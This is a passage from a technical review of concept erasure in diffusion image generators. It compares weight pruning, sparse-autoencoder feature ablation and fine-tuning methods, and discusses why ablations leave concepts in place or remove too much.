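Chavhan and colleagues remove single weights rather than whole units, although they call this pruning neurons. Ablating a hidden unit in one of the widest blocks would require zeroing all 1,280 of its outgoing weights. The top 2% of every row amounts to only about 26 weights per hidden unit on average, so most units keep most of their connections. This may spare other objects that depend on the same units, but the experiment doesn't test what a whole unit contributes. In total, the method removes about 0.12% of the model's weights.

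Chavhan and colleagues found that activations from the first ten steps were enough to find the weights to prune for most concepts, and they suggest that objects form early and details later. But the pruned weights stay at zero for all 50 steps, so this result doesn't show that the weights matter only early. Switching the same weights off only in steps 1 to 10 and, separately, only in steps 11 to 50 would test the timing directly.

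### Results on ten kinds of object

Chavhan and colleagues removed each of ten ImageNet classes in turn, including churches, parachutes and golf balls. They generated 500 images per class and measured how often a ResNet-50 classifier recognised the requested object:

| Method | Accuracy on the erased class | Accuracy on the preserved classes |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.5% | 66.9% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 4.1% | 77.5% |
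| UCE | 2.7% | 80.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 1.8% | 80.4% |

ESD and Forget-Me-Not fine-tune the model, while UCE computes new weights with a formula. ConceptPrune did best on both measures, but its lead over UCE is so small that the two are effectively tied. Removing one object probably also lowered accuracy on the other nine classes by about ten points, to 80.4%, since *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 90.3% for the unedited model on these ten classes.

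The accuracy on preserved classes understates the damage to similar objects. When Chavhan and colleagues removed the English springer, a dog breed, a few related breeds disappeared as well. The accuracy doesn't capture this loss because the springer is the only dog among the ten classes.

To check their rule, Chavhan and colleagues also removed the weights whose scores were higher without the concept. They did this for a painting style, and in the example pictures the object disappeared while the style remained. This is a better control than removing random weights, but they show only a few pictures and report no measurements for objects.

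### Weights that many objects share

Chavhan and colleagues remove several objects at once by zeroing every weight selected for any of them. Deng and colleagues tested this on five of the ten classes. Accuracy fell to 2.7% on the five targets, but it also fell to 52.4% on the other five. Accuracy on gas pumps, which were not a target, fell from 94.7% in the unedited model to 22.5%.

Part of the reason may be that a high score often reflects a weight's general importance. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, applied the same score to the weights that process the prompt in Stable Diffusion. About 53% of the weights they selected were the same whatever the prompt. They wanted to teach the model new objects, not remove any, so they left these general weights alone and fine-tuned the rest. The overlap shows that removal depends heavily on comparing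 the scores with those from prompts that lack the object.

Deng and colleagues made this comparison stricter. They also multiply a weight's score by the similarity between the hidden unit's activations and the output the weight contributes to. This similarity is low if other weights cancel the contribution. The weight's score of 4.0 would fall to 3.6 with a similarity of 0.9, but to 0.4 with a similarity of 0.1. They then subtract the mean score without the object plus one standard deviation, and set negative results to zero. The nearly indifferent weight in the table above would probably fail this test.

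The two methods also treat the steps differently. ConceptPrune removes a weight even if it qualifies in only one of ten steps. Deng and colleagues score a weight by averaging its mean strength across the steps with the share of steps in which it ranks near the top. A weight with a strength of 10 in one step and 0 in the other nine has a mean strength of 1.0 and a share of 0.1, so it scores 0.55. A weight with a steady strength of 0.8 that always ranks near the top scores 0.9. But this ranking depends on the scale of the activations. If every strength were ten times larger, the first weight would score 5.05 and the second 4.5, reversing their order. Normalising the strengths first would avoid this.

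Finally, Deng and colleagues spare any weight selected for at least 60% of the target objects, assuming it has a general function. With ten targets, this spared 1,348 of about 208,000 selected weights, or fewer than 1%. The CLIP score, which rates how well pictures match their captions, fell from 31.4 for the unedited model to 28.3 when they removed all the selected weights. Sparing the shared weights raised it to 29.5, recovering over a third of the loss, and raised accuracy on the targets only from 1.6% to 1.9%.

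This rule depends on a varied list of targets. If all ten targets were dog breeds, the rule would spare the weights used to generate dogs in general. With a single target, every selected weight is shared by 100% of the targets, so the rule as written would spare them all.

With the changes combined, removing five classes left accuracy at 2.1% on the target classes and 76.7% on the others. Pruning can therefore remove several objects with much less damage than ConceptPrune caused, but Deng and colleagues found that image quality still declined as the number of targets increased towards 50.

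### Gradients and cross-attention

A large signal may have little effect on the finished picture, so some methods rank weights by gradients, which researchers also use to rank units in classifiers. SalUn, an earlier unlearning method, takes the gradient of the error in the predicted noise when the prompt names the concept, and fine-tunes only the weights with large gradients. Mansi and colleagues object that this error isn't tied to the concept, since a weight can matter for denoising any picture. They instead use the gradient of the CLIP score between the prompt and the generated image. In their tests, selecting weights by noise error required more than five times as many fine-tuning steps as selecting them by CLIP score.

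They also found that the set of important neurons changed after every fine-tuning step. Pruning some weights may likewise make others more important, but ConceptPrune and Forget-It-All rank the weights only once, in the intact model. Pruning in small batches and ranking again after each one would partly correct for this, as greedy ablation does in classifiers.

Mansi and colleagues look for concept neurons in cross-attention, the part of the network through which the prompt influences the image. Each image position compares itself with a "key" for every word and receives a mixture of the words' "values". Switching off neurons that produce the values should limit what the word "dog" can add to the image. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* reports that *NeurErase* switches these neurons off only during the early denoising steps. Because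 the network is intact during the later steps, this design reveals more about timing than ConceptPrune does.

Deng and colleagues had little success in cross-attention. When they used their ranking to prune different parts of the network for ten objects, the remaining accuracy on the targets was:

| Part of the network | Accuracy on the targets |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward, second matrix | 1.9% |
| Feed-forward, first matrix | 7.0% |
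| Cross-attention, keys | 38.9% |
| Cross-attention, values | 73.4% |

The table shows where zeroing individual weights by this score works best. It does not show that objects are located in the feed-forward blocks, because UCE edits only cross-attention weights and removes objects about as well as ConceptPrune. Another ranking or kind of intervention may work better in other parts of the model.

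### Newer models and a random control

Many newer generators replace Stable Diffusion's original network with a transformer. *EraseAnything++* (2026) notes that models such as Flux have no separate cross-attention layers, so methods that edit those layers can't be applied directly. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) works at a coarser level, finding the blocks that hold particular knowledge and fine-tuning them.

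ConceptPrune doesn't depend on cross-attention, but it also failed on a newer model. *Robust Concept Erasure* tested it on four kinds of object in two versions of Stable Diffusion. In version 1.4, the target was missing from 76% of pictures for churches, 93.5% for parachutes, 99.5% for garbage trucks and 100% for tench, a fish. CLIP scores on everyday captions fell by less than 0.6 from 25.8. In version 3, a transformer, all four objects disappeared from every picture, but the CLIP scores fell from 25.4 to about 15, so the pruned model evidently couldn't draw much else either. The study used its own adaptation of ConceptPrune for version 3, and pruning a smaller share of weights or choosing different layers might have worked better.

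*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* also introduces its own localisation method. The method works on whole weight matrices, called "Unit Neurons", and records each one's response over all the denoising steps, once with a prompt such as "parachute" and once with no text. It selects and fine-tunes the matrices whose two series of responses are not significantly correlated. It selected six matrices for parachutes and six for churches.

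The study includes a random control, which is rare in this literature. Averaged over six concepts, four of them objects, the results were:

| Intervention | Pictures without the target | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 25.8 |
| Fine-tune random matrices, same number | 67.1% | 25.1 |
| Fine-tune random matrices, similar number of weights | 74.5% | 25.2 |
| Zero the selected matrices | 87.5% | 21.5 |
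| Fine-tune the selected matrices | 96.8% | 24.6 |

Fine-tuning random matrices achieved most of the removal. Fine-tuning the right matrices gained 83 percentage points, only about 22 more than fine-tuning a random set of similar size. A fine-tuned model that no longer draws parachutes is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuned parts had been drawing them. Zeroing has less of this problem because it involves no training that could teach random parts to suppress the object.

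Zeroing entire matrices removed fewer targets than fine-tuning and did more damage. Some matrices are apparently used for several concepts. Among 40 concepts, some pairs from different categories had an overlap of 0.71, measured as shared matrices divided by all matrices selected for either concept. Two sets of six matrices that share five would have this overlap. But zeroing an entire matrix is far cruder than removing 2% of its weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about ConceptPrune.

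The selection also varied with the starting noise. For parachutes, the matrices selected with 20 random seeds overlapped by only 45% on average with those selected with 60. By contrast, Deng and colleagues found that using more than five samples per concept hardly improved removal. Their ranking may be more stable, or different sets of weights may remove the same object about equally well.

### Direction and size

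ConceptPrune's score rests on the sizes of weights and activations. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that concepts depend more on the directions of weight vectors than on their lengths. They treat each column of a weight matrix as a vector, and changed the key and value matrices of cross-attention in three ways while the model drew a cat:

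- Halving every weight shortens the vectors but keeps their directions. The cat hardly changed.
- Applying one small rotation to all the vectors in a layer keeps their lengths and the angles between them. The picture shifted clearly away from a cat.
- Rotating each vector separately keeps the lengths but changes the angles between the vectors. The picture quality fell sharply.

They conclude that a vector's direction carries the concept, and that the angles between vectors matter for drawing anything well. The evidence is a few pictures of one animal, a cat. Halving all the weights keeps their relative sizes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would still draw the cat if only the weights most important to it were halved. As with partly scaled units in a GAN, a signal at half strength may still be enough to produce the object.

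The experiment leaves open whether pruning can remove a cat, because zeroing single weights also changes directions. The vector (3, 4) has a length of 5. Zeroing its first entry leaves (0, 4), which is a fifth shorter and turned by 37 degrees. Zeroing the larger entry instead turns the vector by 53 degrees. Within one vector, the largest weights therefore matter most to the direction, so ranking them by size makes some sense. ConceptPrune also compares weights only within a row, so doubling a whole row would not change its selection. The objection applies more to rankings across a whole layer, where rows with large weights have an advantage. Deng and colleagues use such a ranking as an additional filter.

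Using activation norms is a bigger problem because they ignore sign. Suppose a dog gives two hidden units the values 4 and 3, a cat gives them 4 and −3, and an empty garden gives both 0. The norms are the same for dogs and cats, so ConceptPrune would select the same weights for either animal, and removing one might remove the other. The two patterns point in quite different directions, so subtracting the part of the cat's pattern that lies along the dog's direction would leave the cat's pattern with 96% of its length.

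Sun and colleagues remove concepts using directions, applying one rotation to each layer. They compute the rotation to move the target's outputs towards those of a similar substitute while changing other outputs as little as possible. The method can erase 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds, but it changes every weight in the layer, so it doesn't identify any units that generate the object.

A direction can also belong to more than one concept. Some methods record a concept's value vector and subtract whatever lies along it, but *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) points out that the recorded vector can contain structure that the model also uses for other concepts. If a wolf produced the values 4 and 2 in the two hidden units, subtracting the dog's direction would leave only 18% of the wolf's pattern. Subtracting directions would then preserve the cat but not the wolf, unless one could find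 a direction for what dogs have and wolves lack, which is roughly what sparse autoencoders are meant to provide.

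## Ranking and ablating sparse autoencoder features

One unit often contributes to several concepts. In the example of the dog and the cat, the first hidden unit has a value of 4 for both animals, so zeroing it would damage both. The second unit has different values for the two animals, 3 for the dog and −3 for the cat, but it also contributes to both. Each animal has its own combination of values across the two units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of such combinations, called features. An SAE usually has many more features than the layer has units, but only a few are active at any one position. Researchers can rank and ablate features just as they do units.

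### Encoding, editing and decoding

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained an SAE on one cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The block outputs 1,280 numbers at each of 16 × 16 positions. The SAE turns each of these lists, *x*, into a code *z* of 20,480 feature values and then tries to rebuild *x* from the code:

*z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*))
*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*

TopK keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of *W*_dec is one feature's direction. Training mainly minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*, without object labels. It took about 28 hours on one graphics processor, using activations from 81,600 prompts.

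Suppose a tiny SAE keeps one active feature per position and has a dog feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) and a cat feature with direction (0.8, −0.6). The dog's pattern (4, 3) is 5 times the dog direction, and the cat's pattern (4, −3) is 5 times the cat direction. Setting the dog feature to zero removes the dog's pattern and leaves the cat's unchanged. Setting either of the two units to zero would change both patterns.

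An SAE doesn't reconstruct real activations exactly. Suppose a cat's activation is (4.3, −2.6). The SAE encodes it as 5 times the cat direction and decodes it as (4, −3), an error of (0.3, 0.4). If a researcher passes the decoded version on to the next layer, the edit alters this cat even though the dog feature was inactive. The same would happen at every position and denoising step. In Cywiński and Deja's SAE, the decoded activations miss 18% of the variance, so this could do a lot of damage.

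The solution is to keep the original activation and subtract only what the edited features contributed:

*x*′ = *x* − *W*_dec(*z* − *z*′),

where *z*′ is the edited code. Where no edited feature is active, *z*′ equals *z* and the activation stays exactly as it was. Baker uses this form, and so does *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots. Cywiński and Deja report that they preserve the error as well, which amounts to the same thing, although Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, describe their method as replacing the activation with its reconstruction. The drawback of subtracting is that any information about dogs in the part the SAE fails to explain stays in the picture.

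### SAeUron's score

To find the features for an object, Cywiński and Deja compare each feature's share of all activation in two sets of pictures:

score = (feature's mean on the concept) / (sum of all features' means on the concept) − (feature's mean on other concepts) / (sum of all features' means on other concepts).

Here is an invented case for trees:

| Feature | Mean, trees | Share | Mean, other objects | Share | Score |
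|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foliage | 6 | 15% | 1 | 2% | 0.13 |
| Bark | 2 | 5% | 0 | 0% | 0.05 |
| Outdoor background | 10 | 25% | 12 | 24% | 0.01 |
| All others together | 22 | 55% | 37 | 74% | – |
| Total | 40 | 100% | 50 | 100% | – |

The background feature is the most active of the three in pictures of trees, but its score is close to zero because it is equally prominent in pictures of other objects. Because the score compares shares of total activation, a feature can score above zero even when its mean activation is the same in both sets. If the background feature had a mean of 10 in both, the total for other objects would be 48 and the feature's score would be 10/40 − 10/48 = 0.04, nearly as high as bark's, only because the tree pictures have less total activation.

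Like the category contrasts for transformers, this score measures correlation. Cywiński and Deja compute it separately for each denoising step and keep the features above a cut-off that they tune for each object. They use 1.9 features per object on average. In most steps, a simple classifier could recognise the objects from these features alone. Given the same number of random features, a classifier also did much better than guessing, so recognising an object from a feature is weak evidence that the feature causes the model to draw it.

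### Removal by negative scaling

Cywiński and Deja don't set the chosen features to zero. Wherever a feature's value *z* exceeds its average over all pictures, they replace it with

γ × μ × *z*,

where μ is the feature's mean on pictures of the object and γ is a negative number. With *z* = 3, μ = 2 and γ = −5, the new value is −30. The edit therefore subtracts 33 times the feature's direction, eleven times as much as ordinary ablation would. It pushes the activation away from the object, so a successful removal doesn't show that the picture depended on the feature in the first place.

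The best strength varied widely between objects. Cywiński and Deja chose a γ of −1 for flames and waterfalls, −20 for trees and −30 for cats and frogs. γ alone doesn't measure how hard each object is to remove, because the size of the edit also depends on μ.

Strong negative scaling produces activations that rarely or never occur in the generator's normal use. Cassano and colleagues measured this on the 20 objects of the UnlearnCanvas benchmark. At the median strength, 27.6% of the values that SAeUron passed on lay outside the original distribution. A vision-language model flagged artefacts, such as grey blobs that clashed with the surrounding style, in 57% of the edited pictures and 2% of the unedited ones. Neither UA nor IRA would detect these artefacts, since a grey blob in place of a horse counts as a successful removal.

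### ESSI's masks and probes

Baker keeps SAeUron's score but computes it over fewer positions. SAeUron averages over the whole picture, so if horses usually stand on grass, features for grass will score well for "horse". Baker generates 25 pictures per object with SDXL-Turbo, which can generate a picture in one step, and uses the segmentation model SAM 3 to produce a mask of the object in each. Only patches with more than half their pixels inside the mask count towards the score. The comparison set is the masked regions of the other 19 objects.

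Baker's score resembles IoU in that both use a segmentation model to check whether a unit or feature is active on the object. But IoU falls when a unit is also active beside the object, whereas Baker's score excludes everything outside the masks. A feature that is active on both the horse and the grass around it can therefore still score well, as long as it is inactive on the other objects. Baker's score also uses activation strength, so it needs no activation threshold.

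Baker then uses the patches outside the mask to decide how many features to edit. A linear probe learns to tell patches inside the mask from those outside it, using only the top *k* features. Baker looks for the smallest *k* at which the probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe that uses every feature. If the full probe is right on 96% of patches, the target is 91.2%. A binary search finds *k* without testing every value up to the limit of 64.

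This rule has two weaknesses. If birds cover only 4% of the patches, a probe that always predicts "no bird" is right 96% of the time, so a search based on plain accuracy could stop at one useless feature. More fundamentally, removing an object may take more features than detecting it. If eight features are active on every church, one of them is enough to detect the church, but the network may still generate it from the other seven after that one is ablated.

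Baker sets the edit strength γ with another probe, which reads the raw activations and can therefore detect the object through features that the edit did not change. A bisection search finds the weakest γ between −50 and 0 at which this probe recognises at most 5% of the object patches it recognised before the edit. It halves the range twelve times, which narrows γ to within about 0.01. The search uses stored activations, so it generates no new pictures.

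Searching with the probe can settle on too weak a strength. For birds and the sea, the bisection apparently ended at a γ of 0, which is plain ablation, since reusing the same strength to insert these objects changed nothing. The probe no longer detected birds in that block, but nearly all the finished pictures still showed them. Baker points out that later blocks and the prompt can restore an object. With a strength found by generating pictures, the same bird features removed birds almost perfectly.

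### The comparison on 20 objects

Baker compared ESSI with a reimplementation of SAeUron on SDXL-Turbo. Removal here is UA, retention is IRA, and both are means over 20 objects:

| Features chosen by | Strength | Removal | Retention | Operations per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | searched | 93.7% | 98.3% | 250 quadrillion |
| ESSI | searched | 82.7% | 99.5% | 31 quadrillion |
| SAeUron | automatic | 72.2% | 97.8% | 250 quadrillion |
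| ESSI | automatic | 67.6% | 99.0% | 28 trillion |

Selecting features with ESSI takes about 9,000 times fewer operations than with SAeUron. The full saving applies only to the last row, because reaching 82.7% removal with ESSI also requires a search that generates pictures at seven strengths. With that search included, ESSI needs about an eighth of SAeUron's computation, since SAeUron tries eight numbers of features at each strength. SAeUron's automatic row also depends on its search, because Baker kept the number of features the search had found and replaced only the strength.

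With searched strengths, SAeUron removes the object from about five or six more of the 50 target pictures than ESSI, but spoils about eleven more of the other 950. Someone who wants the object gone would probably accept that trade-off. SAeUron's advantage in removal makes sense because the search chooses the number of features by how well they remove the object, while ESSI chooses it by how well they detect it.

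The averages hide large differences between objects. With searched strengths, the mean of removal and retention for trees was 98% with ESSI and 97% with SAeUron. For flowers it was 56% and 97%, and for people 51% and 87%. An edit that does nothing would score 50%, so the features that ESSI chose for people had almost no effect on whether people appeared. Baker used a single seed, so small gaps may be chance, but the gaps for flowers and people are too large for that.

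The choice of block probably matters at least as much as the choice of features. Cassano and colleagues also edited SDXL-Turbo through an SAE, but in a later block, and removed the object from only 13.9% of pictures. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) write that this later block refines colour and style, while the block Baker used controls overall composition. The Baker and Cassano studies also edit the features differently, so the block may not explain the whole gap.

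Baker also used the chosen features to insert objects, for example a sandwich into a picture of a bear. Scaling can't do this, because an inactive feature stays at zero whatever one multiplies it by. Baker instead adds the sandwich features' directions at the position of the bear. The insertion score is the change in a classifier's score for the new object, divided by the average change in its scores for the other 19. Adaptive thresholding, the third method in this table, repeatedly retrains a classifier and drops the features with the smallest weights:

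| Insertion strength | SAeUron | ESSI | Adaptive thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by a probe for insertion | 2.59 | 1.99 | 2.48 |
| Searched removal strength, sign reversed | 2.48 | 2.64 | 2.52 |
| Automatic removal strength, sign reversed | 1.40 | 1.57 | 1.76 |

A different method comes first in each row, so no method is clearly best at insertion, and the best features for removing an object aren't necessarily the best for adding it. The score is also rough because it uses the absolute size of each change. An edit that made the picture look less like a sandwich would count as much as one that made it look more like one.

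### How many features an object needs

Xiahou and colleagues scored the features of four blocks in SDXL-Turbo much as SAeUron does. They picked the block with the highest-scoring feature and kept every feature in that block with at least 20% of the top score. This gave two features for nudity, eight for churches and nine for parachutes. Suppressing a single feature was enough to remove nudity in their examples. For churches, they suppressed each of the five most active features in turn, and none of these edits fully removed the church.

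They suggest that a church has several distinct parts, such as spires and walls, each with its own features. Another possibility is that the features are interchangeable, as units can be. Suppressing one feature at a time can't distinguish between these explanations, but suppressing pairs might. If the spires disappear with one feature and the walls with another, the features produce different parts. If little changes until several are suppressed, they are probably substitutes.

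A count such as "eight features for churches" depends on the particular SAE as well as the generator. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model for recognising actions in videos. With an ordinary SAE, zeroing the 50 features that mattered most to a probe lowered the probe's accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while zeroing 50 random features made no difference. With an SAE trained to keep its features stable from frame to frame, zeroing ten features lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%. The random seed may also matter, because one feature in an SAE can correspond to several in another SAE trained on the same layer, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) points out.

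Xiahou and colleagues also found a way to drop the SAE after the edit. They record the block's output with the features suppressed, then fine-tune the block to produce that output on its own. In one-step generation, this removed churches from 84% of pictures and parachutes from 46%, compared with 50% and 34% for SAeUron. It also avoids running an SAE alongside the generator, which made SDXL-Turbo 73% slower in their four-step test. But because the model has been fine-tuned, it can no longer be used to test what the original features did.

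### Supervised SAEs

If an object's features are scattered, further training can gather them into a single feature. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary SAE and assigns each object the feature with the highest SAeUron score. It then continues the training with two extra terms. One rewards activity in the assigned feature whenever the prompt names its object, and the other discourages object features from varying together with style features.

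For flowers, the top feature's score rose from 0.017 to 0.040. The removal results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved as well:

| | SAeUron | SAEmnesia |
|---|---|---|
| Removal (UA) | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| Other objects retained (IRA) | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| Styles retained (CRA) | 74.1% | 88.5% |
| Settings to try per object | 210 | 7 |

SAEmnesia's search is shorter because only the strength remains to be chosen. SAEmnesia reports that SAeUron has to test seven strengths with up to 30 different feature counts. SAEmnesia kept its advantage when nine objects were removed at once, with a UA of 92% against 64% for SAeUron. But by then the average of IRA and CRA had fallen to 61% for SAEmnesia and 48% for SAeUron, so neither method preserved the rest of the model well.

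Supervision has limits. The list of objects has to exist before training, and the extra terms separate objects from styles but not from other objects, so dogs and cats, for example, still interfere with each other. The labels come from the prompt, so every position in a picture of a bear is labeled "bear", including the forest behind it. A supervised feature is also weaker evidence that the generator has a natural "bear" component, because the training was designed to produce one. Removing the feature still shows that changing the generator's activations along that direction affects bears.

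SAEmnesia also uses negative scaling, and its pictures have similar defects. In a test on 150 images, 18 people found artefacts in 91% of those edited with SAEmnesia and in none of the unedited ones. Cassano and colleagues (2026) therefore use the features only to find the object. Wherever one of the object's features is unusually active, they replace the whole activation at that position and neighbouring ones with the activation from a random position elsewhere in the same picture. This resembles resample ablation, except that the replacement comes from a place where the object seems to be absent.

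With SAEmnesia's features, the automatically measured artefact rate fell from 50% to 16%, while the removal rate fell only from 94.7% to 91.4%. When people compared the two methods and had a preference, they chose replacement 95% of the time. With SAeUron's features, replacing only the detected positions removed the object from 49% of pictures, and also replacing the adjacent positions raised this to 85%.

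This is probably the better way to remove an object, but it tests something different. It overwrites all 1,280 numbers at a position, including information unrelated to the object. Success shows that the features locate the object, but not that they cause the model to draw it, since any other reliable detector might have worked as well.

### SAE features and plain units

There seems to be no published study that ranks the plain units and the SAE features of the same layer by the same score, ablates both, and compares the results. The nearest thing is a comparison by Xiahou and colleagues between ConceptPrune, which zeroes single weights, and SAeUron. The table shows the share of pictures without the object and, in brackets, the FID between edited and unedited pictures of other things:

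| Generator and object | ConceptPrune | SAeUron |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, one step: church | 26% (21) | 50% (19) |
| SDXL-Turbo, one step: parachute | 15% (21) | 34% (30) |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps: church | 22% (28) | 20% (21) |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps: parachute | 21% (30) | 18% (22) |
| SDXL: church | 42% (225) | 20% (21) |
| SDXL: parachute | 76% (122) | 48% (114) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4: church | 28% (70) | 98% (268) |
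| Stable Diffusion 1.4: parachute | 26% (76) | 92% (270) |

The order of the methods changes from one generator to the next, and when one method removes far more of a concept than another, it usually also does much more damage to other pictures. SAeUron removed nearly every church from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but an FID of 268 suggests that it ruined most other pictures too. The first row is the only one where one method is clearly better at both removing the concept and preserving other pictures.

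The settings may matter more than the methods. On the same version of Stable Diffusion, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* found that ConceptPrune removed churches and parachutes from most pictures, rather than from about a quarter of them. The two methods also act on different parts of the network, and ConceptPrune deletes weights while the other method reverses activations. So we can't tell from the comparison whether features are better targets than units.

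Comparing units with features fairly would be fairly easy. One could score the 1,280 units of SAeUron's block in the same way as its features, then replace the highest-scoring units or features with their typical values where trees are absent. The number replaced would be increased until both methods removed equally many trees. Whichever method did less damage to other objects would have the better target for ablation. The test would need held-out pictures, because a search through 20,480 features is more likely to find a chance match than a search through 1,280 units.

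It should also include a simple direction, such as the mean activation on trees minus the mean on everything else. Cassano and colleagues cite a benchmark for language models in which simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. The dog and cat example shows only that some direction can separate concepts that share units, and finding that direction may not require an SAE. Baker concedes that individual units may serve fewer concepts than people assume, and that SAEs might then be unnecessary.

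## Why ablation leaves the concept in place or removes too much

If a church generator still draws trees after the 20 top-ranked tree units are ablated, either those units have little influence on trees, or they do influence trees but the rest of the network can produce trees without them. Inserting the same units, which means forcing them on, helps to distinguish the two cases. If this makes trees appear beside a building, the units do influence trees, and the removal failed for another reason. If it has no effect even in places where trees are plausible, it makes sense to change the ranking first.

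### The object stays because other units draw it

Unit 314 in the fifth layer of the kitchen generator predicts large windows with 78.2% accuracy. Bau and colleagues compared its peak activation in 800 pictures with windows covering more than 5% of the image and 800 without such windows, and set the cut-off at 8.03. At that accuracy, the unit would misclassify about 350 of the 1,600 pictures. Some of these errors are pictures with a large window in which the unit is inactive, so ablating it can't remove the window.

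When some windows survive the ablation, a researcher can check how active the ablated units were in those pictures beforehand. If they were mostly inactive, the ranking covers only some kinds of window. The researcher can then rank the units again on the surviving windows alone and add the highest-ranked units to the ablated set.

If the ablated units were active on the surviving windows, many units together may represent each window. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how many units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer are needed to mark a concept's pixels. They thresholded each unit's activation map, much as in *Network Dissection*, and learned one weight per unit so that the weighted sum predicted which pixels belonged to the concept. Performance peaked at about 16 units for objects, 8 for parts and materials, and 128 for colours. For 76% of the concepts, the weighted combination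 of all units did at least as well as the best single unit. Most of the exceptions were very small objects or had few training examples.

These counts are for detecting a concept in the layer, and removing it may take more units, as with SAE features. The overlap ranking should still be a fair guide to which units to add, because the learned weights correlated significantly with the units' IoUs for 82% of concepts in this layer. Fong and Vedaldi also found that combining units helped more in networks trained without human labels. GANs are trained without labels too, so they may spread objects across more units than classifiers do, but *Net2Vec* did not test any generators.

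*Frivolous Units* (2019) estimates redundancy by applying principal component analysis to a layer's activations and counting how many units are redundant if 5% of the variance may go unexplained. For example, if ten combinations of units account for 95% of the variance in 60 units, about 50 are redundant. After a failed removal, a more direct method would be to predict the maps of the 20 ablated units from the other 492. A good prediction would show that the layer still contains the information, although, as with any probe, the later layers might not use it. Extending the removal curve past 20 units would test whether they do.

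### The object stays because later layers compensate

The rest of the network may also partly compensate for an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models, where ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so training with missing units can't be the only cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of the effect to a limited set of neurons in the last layer, but finds signs of other mechanisms.

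*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2-small, in which three attention heads help the model complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Ablating all three changed the model's preference for the correct name (originally 2.57) by only 0.28, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. Ablating the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

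To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the first set, and rank the components by how much the effect grows. Here is how this might look for trees, with invented numbers:

| Unit outside the first 20 | Tree area lost, first 20 on | Further tree area lost, first 20 off | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 points | 12 points | 12 |
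| Ordinary tree unit | 4 points | 4 points | 0 |
| Irrelevant unit | 0 points | 0 points | 0 |

In the intact generator, the backup looks the same as the irrelevant unit. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so no ranking based on these measures is guaranteed to find backups. In GPT-2-small, their method, which first removes a set of heads, separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking from the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right components first.

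For the church generator, this would take 984 ablations per picture, two for each of the 492 remaining units. The growth column helps explain why a removal failed, but the column before it is a better ranking for someone who only wants to remove the trees, because the ordinary tree unit is worth ablating too. The method can still miss interchangeable backups, as in the two-unit toy case.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the apparent backups are counterweights, which oppose the ablated component all the time rather than switching on when it is removed. Suppose one unit adds 10 to a tree signal, a second always subtracts 40% of what the first adds, and other units add 5. The total is 10 − 4 + 5 = 11. With the first unit off, the second subtracts nothing and the total is 5. The signal has dropped by 6 instead of 10, even though no backup has switched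 on.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal instead of only deleting it. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

contribution = own part + γ × λ.

The signal strength λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with it reversed, and a counterweight has a negative slope γ. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of the response range. A component that switched on only after a failure would show a flat line followed by a bend. On the GPT-2-small task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against sudden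 switching in those seven heads, but it doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

The same test would work in an image generator. A researcher could scale the tree units to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their activation and measure how much a suspected backup contributes at each level.

Evidence from vision models is much coarser. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) studies an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. In the smallest version, replacing the outputs of the six attention blocks with their means, one block at a time, lowered accuracy by amounts that add up to about 3 points. Replacing all six together lowered it by 20.6 points. Across three model sizes and both kinds of block, the drop from replacing blocks together was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate drops.

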